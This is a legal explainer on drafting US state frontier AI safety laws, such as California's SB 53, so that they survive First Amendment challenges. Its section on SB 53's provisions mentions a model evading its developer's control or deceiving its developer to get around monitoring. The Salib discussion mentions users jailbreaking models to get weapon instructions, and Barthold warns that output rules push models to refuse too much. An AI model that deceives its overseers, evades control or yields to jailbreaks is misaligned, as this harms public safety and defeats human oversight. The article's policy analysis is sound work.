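# Drafting AI safety laws to withstand First Amendment challenge

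## How a First Amendment challenge to an AI safety law works

AI safety laws are meant to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence systems may cause. The most ambitious ones deal with catastrophic risk, the risk that an AI model contributes to mass casualties or very large damage. They apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

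Developers and free-speech groups object that many AI laws restrict what people may say or force companies to speak. They rely on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from abridging "the freedom of speech". A court that agrees can stop a state from enforcing its law. The law's wording matters a good deal because courts choose a test based on what the text regulates, and some tests are much harder to pass than others.

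### What the First Amendment covers

The Free Speech Clause mainly binds government. A state order requiring a developer to train its model to refuse questions about nerve agents raises a constitutional question, while the developer's private choice to do so does not. According to *Freedom of Speech* (2024), a Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress and their staff, the clause applies to federal, state and local laws and to single acts of enforcement, such as a prosecution.

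The government can violate the First Amendment by forcing people to speak as well as by silencing them. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that West Virginia could not force schoolchildren to salute the flag. In 1977 it held that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering up the state motto on a license plate. Lawyers call this compelled speech, and it includes disclosures required of businesses. A law that orders a company to publish information about its products regulates the company's speech, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*.

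In First Amendment law, "speech" includes photographs, films and video games, and the Supreme Court has said that it also includes creating and disseminating information. Editorial choices are speech too. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court said that social media platforms engage in expression when they decide which views to carry. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) argues from precedent that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that AI companies exercise editorial control when they select training data, set alignment objectives and shape guardrails. If courts accept either argument, a law governing the content of a model's output would be a regulation of speech.

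A law that mainly restricts non-expressive conduct may face no First Amendment review, even when the business it regulates deals in speech. A bookshop, for example, has to obey the health code. The government can also punish a few historically unprotected kinds of speech, including fraud, defamation and obscenity.

### Content-based and content-neutral laws

Once a court decides that a law regulates protected speech, it usually asks whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its topic or message. A law that burdens speech for some other reason is content-neutral. For example, a city's limit on the volume of concerts in a park is content-neutral, while a ban on songs about the mayor is content-based. A ban on only those songs that criticize the mayor is also viewpoint-based, which courts treat as an especially serious form of content discrimination.

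As a rough test, a law is content-based if an official must read or hear the speech to know whether someone broke it. But the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has said a law may look at content to draw otherwise neutral lines, provided that no content-based purpose lies behind it. The same review reports that the Court found the federal law against TikTok content-neutral on its face. That law singled out the app because a foreign adversary controlled it, regardless of what videos people posted there.

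Calling a rule a regulation of conduct also does not by itself exempt it from First Amendment scrutiny. Colorado banned treating minors with conversion therapy, which aims to change a patient's sexual orientation or gender identity. The state defended the ban as a regulation of professional conduct that only incidentally affected speech. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court rejected that defense 8–1 for talk therapy, as Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026) reports. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny and, in SCOTUSblog's reading, strongly hinted that the ban would fail.

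### The tests

Strict scrutiny is the usual test for content-based laws. The government must prove that it has a compelling interest, that the law is narrowly tailored to that interest, and that no less restrictive means would serve it. A law fails if it covers far more speech than the problem requires, and it can fail if it leaves much of the problem unaddressed. In 2011, the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, even though it accepts protecting children as a compelling interest.

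Intermediate scrutiny is easier on the government, and it comes in more than one version. The version for conduct that mixes speech with something else comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card in protest. Under the O'Brien test the law must:

- fall within the government's constitutional power
- further an important or substantial interest
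- serve that interest for reasons unrelated to suppressing expression
- restrict speech no more than is essential to the interest.

The last requirement is less strict than it sounds. The government does not have to choose the least restrictive means, as long as it does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. O'Brien lost because the government wanted draft cards kept intact for administrative reasons that had nothing to do with what he meant by burning his.

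For commercial speech, such as advertising, courts use the test in *Central Hudson* (1980). If the advertising is lawful and not misleading, the government must show that it has a substantial interest, that the law directly advances that interest, and that the restriction is no more extensive than necessary. Under later cases, a reasonable fit between the restriction and the interest satisfies the last requirement. In *Central Hudson*, New York had forbidden electric utilities to run advertisements promoting the use of electricity. The Court accepted energy conservation as a substantial interest but struck down the ban because it also covered advertising that would not have raised consumption.

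*Zauderer* review, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, is the lenient test for laws that make businesses disclose things. It applies when a law requires "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the company's own goods or services. The requirement must be reasonably related to preventing deception or, in many courts, to some other adequate government interest, and it must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. Country-of-origin labels on meat have passed this test. When a disclosure law does not qualify for it, courts apply *Central Hudson* if they see the disclosure as commercial speech and strict scrutiny if they don't. Judges disagree about where these boundaries lie. In *xAI v. Bonta*, a federal judge declined to apply *Zauderer* to California's training-data disclosure law and used *Central Hudson* instead.

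The level of scrutiny a court applies often decides the case. The Congressional Research Service reviewed lawsuits over state laws that limit minors' access to social media and found that courts applying strict scrutiny have generally ruled against the state. Outcomes under intermediate scrutiny have been less predictable. A federal trial judge applied it to a Florida law and blocked the law as "an extraordinarily blunt instrument", but a federal appeals court applied the same test and let the law take effect during the appeal.

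### Why the fight usually comes before enforcement

A company that thinks a law violates the First Amendment can challenge it without first breaking it and waiting to be prosecuted. The company sues the official who would enforce the law, often the state attorney general, on the ground that the threat of enforcement already discourages protected speech. Because the lawsuit can last for years, the company asks at the start for a preliminary injunction, an order that forbids enforcement until the case is over. If the law is about to take effect, the company may also ask for a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that also forbids enforcement.

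The Supreme Court calls a preliminary injunction an extraordinary remedy. To get one, the plaintiff must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. In speech cases, a plaintiff that shows it is likely to win tends to meet the other requirements too, because courts have long treated even a brief loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable harm.

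Both sides have strong reasons to fight at this point. Without an injunction, the company must give up the speech in dispute for the length of the case or risk penalties. If the judge grants one, the state cannot enforce its law, and the judge has usually already said that the law is probably unconstitutional. The timing also affects drafting, because nobody has enforced the law yet and the state cannot point to a history of sensible enforcement. The judge has only the statute's text, any legislative findings and some sworn statements from each side.

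A Minnesota case shows how a state can defeat a request for preliminary relief without a ruling that its law is constitutional. On May 7, 2026, the state banned AI "nudification", the use of AI to turn pictures of people into nude or sexual ones. The developer xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, calling it "an overbroad, content-based ban on free speech", CBS News reported. The court refused a temporary restraining order on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes the judge's main reasons, which were that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner and that the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State".

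The ruling against xAI had a recent precedent. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, which hears appeals from Minnesota, held that a state legislator had waited too long to seek an injunction against the state's election deepfake law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The legislator had waited 16 months, while xAI had waited less than three. The judge in xAI's case left the constitutional issues for later, saying they "deserve, and will receive, full consideration", and xAI said it would appeal, as the Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Ban* reported.

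Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), a critical commentary on the ruling, predicts that higher courts will eventually strike the law down because of how it is drafted. The statute does not require that the person in the picture objected or that the provider knew what the user was doing, and it does not exempt medical, artistic or political images. Minnesota's earlier law against sharing intimate images without consent had many of those limits, and it survived strict scrutiny in the state's supreme court in 2020. The order of September 4 did not change the statute's text, and a future challenger may sue sooner.

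Other plaintiffs have won. In September 2026, a federal judge restricted enforcement of a Montana law that required disclosures on deepfake campaign material (Ambarian, 2026, *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*). The order protected a former state lawmaker and his political action committee (O'Neil, 2026, *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*).

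### What a frontier safety law contains

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the model for the laws that followed it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

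The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the bill's duties apply to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

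The statute's definition of catastrophic risk has two parts. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. And the incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
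- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out risk from information that anyone can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than this kind of AI model.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and manages risk from models it uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification.

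Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. Smaller companies need only list a few facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how much third parties were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

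Developers must report incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. Reportable incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

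The act gives whistleblower protection to employees who work on the risk of such incidents. They may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and a developer may not stop them or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

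The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. It applies to a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework, or that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers, even though several of the duties apply to them.

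Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect the same day. It adds a yearly independent third-party audit starting in 2028 and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Congress could still displace both laws and SB 53. A Senate draft from September 2026 would override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

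### A sample bill

Nothing in SB 53 tells a developer what its model may or may not say. A legislator might find that timid and go straight for the danger, with a bill of one clause:

> No developer may offer a model that gives users instructions for a mass-casualty weapon.

A challenger would call this sample bill content-based on its face because whether a model complies depends on what its output is about. A model may explain how to bake bread but not how to culture anthrax. To enforce the clause, the attorney general would have to read the output and judge what it means. Texas passed a similarly structured law that required platforms to filter out content that promotes self-harm, substance abuse and other listed harms to minors. A trial court described the requirement as "as content based as it gets", according to the Congressional Research Service, and blocked it. (An appeals court later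 affirmed on other grounds.) The state might answer that the sample bill regulates a product, but after *Chiles* a court will look past that label if speech triggers the penalty.

Strict scrutiny would then apply. Few judges would doubt that preventing mass murder is a compelling interest, so the dispute would be over whether the clause is narrowly tailored. The clause is weak on this point. It has no exception for facts found in any university library, or for a government laboratory that studies defenses. "Instructions" could cover a history of the Manhattan Project or a chapter of a microbiology textbook. The clause applies to a student with a small model as well as to the largest companies, regardless of whether the developer knew of the problem or had spent months trying to prevent it. A challenger would add that the state could have tried a less restrictive measure first, such as requiring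 developers to test and secure their models.

The state could point out that the clause takes no side in any debate. In *Chiles*, Justice Elena Kagan, joined only by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, suggested that a law that is content-based but viewpoint-neutral might merit a different level of scrutiny, as *The Counselor Will See You Now—And So Will the First Amendment* describes. A better precedent for the state is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court treated a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups as a regulation of speech, reviewed it under a demanding standard and upheld it. But that ban, unlike the sample bill, applied only to people who knew what kind of group they were helping, and only to help they gave in coordination with it.

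## Three views of how much careful drafting can achieve

Lawyers who write about AI and speech disagree over whether redrafting could save the sample bill. Some think it needs only trimming, because a model's output is nobody's protected speech. Others think no wording will save it as long as it controls what a model may output. Lawyers in the middle think the doctrine is so unsettled that wording can decide a case.

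### Salib: outputs are nobody's protected speech

Salib (2024) argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that programmers write ordinary software line by line, but a model like ChatGPT acquires its parameters in training, and people cannot reliably predict its behavior by reading those parameters. A legislature therefore cannot specify safe code in a rule or guarantee safety by regulating the training data. It has to let developers train the model, require someone to test its outputs, and attach legal consequences to dangerous ones. Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, calls other strategies "second-best, at best".

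He adds that a good rule needs a margin of safety because users "jailbreak" models, finding prompts that get around their safety training. If a model explains during testing how to make tear gas or rat poison, it may explain how to make the nerve agent VX once millions of people try to trick it, so regulators should be able to act on the less dangerous instructions.

That margin is hard to defend if outputs are protected speech. Salib thinks a ban on only the deadliest instructions might survive strict scrutiny, but a ban with a margin might fail the narrow tailoring requirement. Courts might instead use the test from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which lets the government punish advocacy of crime only if the speaker means to bring about imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Developers usually intend to prevent such action, and a safety law has to apply long before the harm is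 imminent. Salib concludes that the most effective safety laws would be hard to defend in court, and that laws narrow enough to survive would prevent much less harm.

His way out is to deny that outputs are protected speech at all. He eliminates the possible speakers one by one:

- **The developer.** A video game designer has something to convey. The developer of a general model wants it to be able to say almost anything, including things the developer has never thought about or would reject. ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a beetle that OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing about.
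- **The user.** People prompt a model to get something new, not to hear their own thoughts repeated.
- **The model.** The Constitution gives speech rights to people, and software is not a person.
- **The company.** A corporation's speech rights derive from those of the people in it. If none of them has a claim to the output, the corporation has none either.

Salib still finds two weaker First Amendment interests. One is the public's interest in hearing what models produce. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the government kept out a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. The Supreme Court recognized the academics' interest in hearing him but required only a legitimate, good-faith reason for excluding him. The other interest is in using models as tools for speaking, which would bring intermediate scrutiny. Here Salib relies on *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986),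 in which the Court upheld a zoning rule restricting where adult cinemas could open, because the city was trying to prevent crime, not suppress films. Salib argues that a limit on bioweapon instructions is similarly meant to prevent mass death.

*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, published in 2024 on the legal website Lawfare, applied the same reasoning to SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom later vetoed. The bill would have required frontier developers either to certify that they had reasonably ruled out certain extremely hazardous capabilities or to take precautions against misuse. Critics said it censored speech by restricting the release of model weights, citing rulings from the 1990s that treated computer code as speech. The article argues that no human writes model weights or can read them, and that the bill restricted them because of what they do.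 Courts have upheld that kind of restriction even for source code, which people write and read. The article compares the bill to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is valid even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies.

A drafter who agreed with Salib would keep the sample bill's target but define its scope more precisely. The clause would cover material help in making especially dangerous weapons, but it would leave out general chemistry and would not address politics. It could also include the safety margin. Some laws would still go too far, according to both works. The Lawfare article gives the examples of a law against AI criticism of the government and safety standards that officials deliberately make impossible to meet. Salib is unsure that a ban on bigoted outputs would survive, because it would single out a viewpoint.

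Another Lawfare article groups Salib with Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy, who argue that no human speaker knows what a model's output will be as the model generates it, and with David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison, who argue that frontier models have no intent to communicate.

### TechFreedom and FIRE: a rule about outputs is a rule about speech

Barthold, internet policy counsel at the think tank TechFreedom, focuses on the reader's interests. One of his most useful cases is *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court reversed a Los Angeles bookseller's conviction for possessing an obscene book. The ordinance applied whether or not he knew what was in the book. The Court reasoned that a seller who is liable for the contents of every book will stock only those he has checked, so the public will lose lawful books as well as obscene ones. Barthold argues that output rules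 would similarly lead AI companies to make their models refuse too much.

This argument is a problem for Salib because it applies even without a speaker. A user may have a right to read the answer about the rootworm even if it expresses nobody's thoughts.

Barthold also defends the developer's own rights. In *Hurley* (1995), the Supreme Court protected the organizers of a St. Patrick's Day parade who had let almost anyone march, so a speaker can combine many voices without closely editing them and still have First Amendment protection. He also recalls that when Google's image generator produced Asian Vikings and Black Nazis in early 2024, the public blamed Google, and Google changed the system. A Lawfare reply to Salib compares selecting data and fine-tuning a model to hiring reporters and setting a newspaper's editorial direction, though it admits that developers do not intend or foresee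 everything their models produce.

Barthold then considers the redrafts that a clever legislator might try:

- **Call the model a product.** Books and films are products too, and a disturbing message does not make them defective. "When a book binding explodes, call me," he writes.
- **Impose a duty of care.** When the product is speech, he says, this becomes "a duty to censor".
- **Regulate the company's conduct.** Colorado tried this argument against a web designer who did not want to make sites for gay weddings, and defenders of the Texas and Florida social media laws tried it against the platforms. The Supreme Court rejected it both times.

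The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech nonprofit, takes a similar position. In *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech*, Coleman (2026) told Kentucky lawmakers that the Constitution protects people when they design, deploy or use AI to communicate. He listed the kinds of rules most at risk, including limits on what a general-purpose chatbot may output, identity checks and mandatory labels. FIRE also warns that if courts deny protection to AI speech, nothing would stop officials from dictating outputs. Barthold makes the same point by asking readers to imagine their political opponents controlling those outputs.

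These groups would still allow a fair amount of law. FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) points to existing rules on fraud, forgery, defamation, discrimination and election interference, which punish the person responsible whether they used a pen or a chatbot. FIRE wants any new law to be "narrow, precise, and focused on actionable conduct". Coleman adds that laws are more likely to survive if they do not single out a technology. Barthold would let states regulate an AI company's data practices, cybersecurity and energy use, ban the use of models for racially discriminatory hiring, and forbid chatbots from falsely claiming a professional license.

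A drafter who accepted this view would delete the sample bill's only clause. A new law could punish people who misuse models, or could require companies to secure their computers.

This leaves a lot out as a plan for preventing catastrophes. Fraud and defamation suits come after the harm, and Salib points out that the threat of damages is a weak deterrent here because no company could pay for the harm from a pandemic. FIRE's testimony and its 2026 statement do not discuss catastrophic risk. Barthold discusses it mainly in a footnote, where he calls harm from superhuman AI speculative and compares it to a Bond villain secretly taking over every major newspaper. The sample bill covers a more ordinary risk, that of a person using a model to help build a weapon. Barthold notes that companies already try to stop their models from giving such help, but he treats this as their editorial choice.

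### Sokhansanj and Arnold: wording can decide a case

Sokhansanj and Arnold, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, argue that First Amendment doctrine is becoming less predictable and that drafting choices therefore matter more than many policymakers assume. One of their examples is a 2024 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The court blocked a state law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech, misinformation and other categories chosen by the state. But it suggested that California could require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies. That requirement would still inform the public about how platforms moderate posts, without making companies discuss contested topics in the state's terms.

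They also warn that when a badly written law loses in court, it can create a precedent that later helps defeat better laws, including laws on other subjects. The Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *NIFLA v. Becerra* concerned notices in crisis pregnancy centers, and courts now use it to judge warnings about chemicals in consumer products.

Their argument is about transparency laws, and they give specific advice on writing disclosure duties. It is weaker for the sample bill because a well-drafted disclosure law may qualify for *Zauderer* review, while a ban on certain outputs has no equally lenient test available unless a court first accepts something like Salib's theory. A drafter can still use their method by looking for the feature that triggers the harder test and asking whether the law really needs it.

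### Do courts look past a law's form?

All three views depend on how courts treat a redrafted law. Barthold's objection would fail if judges simply accepted the wording, and the wording would hardly matter if they looked only at what lawmakers hoped to achieve.

Courts look past a state's labels. When Virginia classed the NAACP's efforts to find plaintiffs for civil rights cases as improper solicitation, the Supreme Court held in 1963 that a state cannot foreclose constitutional rights "by mere labels". *Chiles*, decided a few weeks after Barthold published his paper, applied the same principle to talk therapy. A Minnesota bill introduced in March 2026 would go further and amend the state constitution so that its free-speech clause did not cover AI, but as Barthold notes, a state cannot change the federal First Amendment that way.

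A law's purpose is harder to fix through drafting. *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) is the main case for the view that a bad purpose can invalidate a law that looks like business regulation. Drug company salespeople used pharmacy records to learn what each doctor prescribed. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and drug companies from using them that way, unless the doctor consented. Researchers could still buy the same data. The state said it was regulating commerce and protecting privacy. The Supreme Court struck the law down 6–3 because it singled out marketing and drug companies, and because the legislature's findings showed that it wanted to weaken the salespeople's message. The law failed even though salespeople could still talk to doctors, because the Court treats a content-based burden on speech much like a ban.

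The Court also said in *Sorrell* that ordinary regulation of commerce or conduct may burden speech incidentally. It added that Vermont would have had a different case if it had protected the records more consistently and allowed disclosure only in a few well-justified situations. The law therefore failed because of its selective design, not its subject. A state that barred developers from training on virology papers so that models could not discuss them would probably face the same problem. A rule protecting all confidential medical records from use in training would be much easier to defend.

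*Minneapolis Star* (1983) shows that a law's design alone can make it unconstitutional. Minnesota taxed the paper and ink used by publications, but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year. In 1974 the publishers of only 14 of the state's 388 paid newspapers owed anything, and a single company paid about two-thirds of the total. The Court found no sign that Minnesota wanted to punish anyone, and said that a challenger does not have to prove a bad motive, although Barthold describes the case as a failed attempt to pass off suppression of speech as a rule about paper and ink. The justices objected to a special tax that fell on the press, and mostly on a few large papers, when the state could have used its general sales tax. A government with that power could use it to threaten critics. The same reasoning could threaten any law that covers only a handful of AI developers, though a court would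 first have to accept that they resemble the press.

Judges are much less willing to search for hidden motives. O'Brien argued that Congress had banned the burning of draft cards to silence protesters, and some members' statements supported him. The Court refused to strike down an otherwise valid law on that ground. A federal judge was similarly cautious in March 2026, when xAI cited a passage in a state senate analysis to argue that California's training-data law was really an attempt to root out bias. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the judge noted that the passage came from a supporter's testimony, not a legislator, and that nothing in the law required disclosures about bias.

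A good purpose helps a law less than a bad purpose hurts it. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Court held that a law that is content-based on its face gets strict scrutiny even if its aim is innocent. Salib therefore needs his claim about outputs. In *Renton*, the Court let a city's law refer to content in pursuit of a separate goal, but Salib can rely on that case confidently only if a court sees models as tools for speech rather than as speech.

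A legislator might try to save the sample bill with a new label:

> A model that gives users instructions for a mass-casualty weapon is a defective product.

The penalty still depends on the model's answers, so a court that considers outputs speech would treat the two versions alike. A duty to protect model weights from theft is different in substance, because a developer can break it before the model has answered any questions.

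### What each view has to concede

Salib's theory has little support in court so far. The best-known ruling comes from Florida, where a mother sued Character.AI after her teenage son's suicide. In 2025 the trial judge doubted that the chatbot's words were protected speech and refused to dismiss the case. It later settled without an appeal. The judge relied on a separate opinion in *Moody* by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had raised, but not answered, the question of whether a human makes an expressive choice when an AI model classifies posts as hateful.

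Salib's precedents on listening can also be challenged. *Kleindienst* was an immigration case, and Cass Sunstein has argued that it has little bearing on listeners in other settings. Salib replies by citing *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), in which the Court upheld limits on face-to-face interviews with prisoners, but judges defer to prison officials for reasons specific to prisons. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) favors Barthold. The Court struck down a requirement that Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Salib reads the case as being about the danger of forcing dissenters to identify themselves, but the opinion rests on the recipient's rights.

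Salib's argument has a technical weakness too. It relies on the fact that, when he wrote the article, developers could steer outputs only at a high level. The more precisely companies can shape what a model says, the more easily they can claim its outputs as their own expression. Salib also acknowledges that fine-tuning a model might be an expressive act even if its outputs are not the developer's speech.

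TechFreedom and FIRE have to accept that drafting can change a great deal. Barthold agrees that states may regulate cybersecurity, so a legislature that replaces an output ban with a duty to guard model weights is regulating something he accepts it can regulate. He also concedes that some rules about speech could survive strict scrutiny, such as a requirement that chatbots refer suicidal users to a crisis line and a ban on persuading minors to kill themselves. If preventing one death can justify a narrow rule, preventing thousands might too. Barthold acknowledges that the part of *Moody* he relies on was not strictly necessary to the Court's decision. The Court also left open how it would treat algorithms that respond only to users' behavior.

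Sokhansanj and Arnold cannot promise that careful drafting will succeed. California's training-data law requires only high-level summaries and avoids contested topics, yet the judge who refused to block it said xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". Careful wording also cannot help a legislature that is determined to control what models say, because it would want to keep the features that reveal that aim, such as a penalty that depends on the model's answer.

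## Placing security and testing duties on developers instead of rules on outputs

A legislature that wants to prevent catastrophes does not have to write rules about what models say. It can impose process duties, which require a developer to do certain things while it builds or runs a model, whatever the model's answers are. The main ones are:

- securing model weights against theft
- testing models for dangerous capabilities
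- keeping the ability to shut a model down
- logging how the company trains, tests and runs its models
- reporting serious incidents
- protecting employees who warn of danger.

California's SB 53 already uses some of these duties. The vetoed SB 1047 would also have required a "kill switch", according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend further safety plans, which Mills expects to include outside evaluators and wider incident reporting.

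Security and testing duties cover dangers that the sample bill misses. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, so a rule about what the developer offers to users would not stop the thief. A model that breaks into a power company's computers may never give anyone instructions. Inspectors can also check a company's security measures and test records before anything goes wrong.

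Security duties are legally attractive because no one has to read a model's answers to check whether its developer secured the weights. But some process duties come much closer to regulating speech than others.

### General laws that happen to affect speakers

The best outcome for a state is a ruling that the First Amendment does not apply to the duty. The main precedent is *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). An undercover deputy sheriff saw customers having sex and soliciting prostitution in an adult bookstore in New York. The county sued to close the store for a year under a public health law that covered any building used for prostitution. The owner objected that the closure would stop him from selling books.

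The Supreme Court ruled against the bookstore owner 6–3. The sexual activity in the aisles expressed nothing, so the Court did not apply even the *O'Brien* test, and the owner could sell the same books somewhere else. The Court said that a rule about conduct needs First Amendment review in two situations: when expressive conduct triggers the penalty, as when O'Brien burned his draft card, and when the law inevitably singles out people engaged in expression, as Minnesota's tax on paper and ink did.

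A law requiring every company to secure its dangerous technology would fit *Arcara* well. A law that applies only to frontier developers is more vulnerable because a challenger can compare it to the ink tax. A state drafter should also check the state's constitution, because New York's highest court protected the bookstore under New York's free-expression clause after the Supreme Court had ruled against it.

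### Two cases about computer code

Some process duties affect whether a developer may distribute a model, and the closest precedents for those concern software.

*Junger v. Daley*, which the Sixth Circuit decided in 2000, arose because law professor Peter Junger wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Federal rules treated posting them on the internet as an export that required a license. The rules did not cover printed code, so officials let him export a paper chapter of his textbook but said an electronic copy containing the same software would need a license. The trial judge upheld the rules, reasoning that encryption code was not expressive enough for First Amendment protection.

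The Sixth Circuit reversed. It compared source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that what the code can do matters when a judge weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. The court pointed to intermediate scrutiny as the test and said that the government must show harms that are "real, not merely conjectural". Because the government had just amended its rules, the court sent the case back without deciding whether they were valid or whether Junger could post his code.

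The Second Circuit fully upheld a restriction on distributing software in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley published a magazine for hackers. In 1999 its website ran an article about DeCSS, a program that removes the encryption from DVDs, and included the program itself. Corley said that leaving it out would have been like printing a story about a picture without the picture. Eight film studios sued him under a federal copyright statute that bans distributing tools designed mainly to defeat such protections. The trial judge ordered him not to post the program or knowingly link to copies of it, and the appeals court affirmed.

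The Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech, because programmers learn from reading it. But it held that the statute applied to DeCSS only because the program could make a computer unlock a DVD, and that this capability was not speech. It compared the ban to a law against skeleton keys, which would be content-neutral even if some of the keys had slogans on them. The court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban. Corley had not suggested any way to prevent instant worldwide distribution of the tool while restricting less speech.

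*Corley* predates *Reed*, which made judges look more closely at whether a law's text draws lines based on content, but *Corley*'s reasoning has held up so far. In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), the D.C. Circuit also treated the copyright statute's rules as content-neutral.

Model weights look like an easier case for the state than DeCSS, a program for evading copyright locks, because people wrote DeCSS and other people could read it. Lawfare's 2024 defense of SB 1047 adds that even if courts find weights partly expressive, they should apply the same intermediate scrutiny they apply to such programs.

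### Three duties under the *O'Brien* test

Duties to secure model weights, test for weapons uplift and withhold models that fail should all pass the first two steps of the *O'Brien* test. Protecting public safety is an ordinary power of the states, and Congress can regulate companies that sell across state lines. Preventing mass casualties is clearly an important interest. Lawfare notes that the Supreme Court has accepted much smaller aims as substantial, such as preserving access to broadcast television. The state would still need evidence that the danger is real. The harder questions are whether the state's interest is unrelated to suppressing expression and whether the law burdens more speech than it needs to.

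A duty to secure model weights against theft is easy to defend for two reasons. The state wants to stop a thief from using the model to hurt people, whatever views the model's output expresses. The duty also doesn't stop any speech, since the company only has to pay for better security and can still train and release whatever it likes. A court might well follow *Arcara* and not apply *O'Brien*.

The duty is harder to defend if it also stops developers from publishing their weights, as some do so that others can study and adapt the models. That would restrict distribution, as the export rules did in *Junger*, and the state would need to rely on *Corley* and show that the rule restricts weights because of what they enable a computer to do. If the rule applied only to models trained on certain subjects, a court would probably call it content-based.

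A shutdown requirement is nearly as safe from First Amendment challenge as a security duty, provided that officials do not decide when to use the switch. A governor who could turn off a model after an unwelcome answer would have power over speech. A logging requirement is also low-risk unless it makes companies record which users asked about which topics. Whistleblower protection limits what an employer may do to its staff and lets more people speak. Incident-reporting requirements make a company speak, so a court may review them as compelled disclosures.

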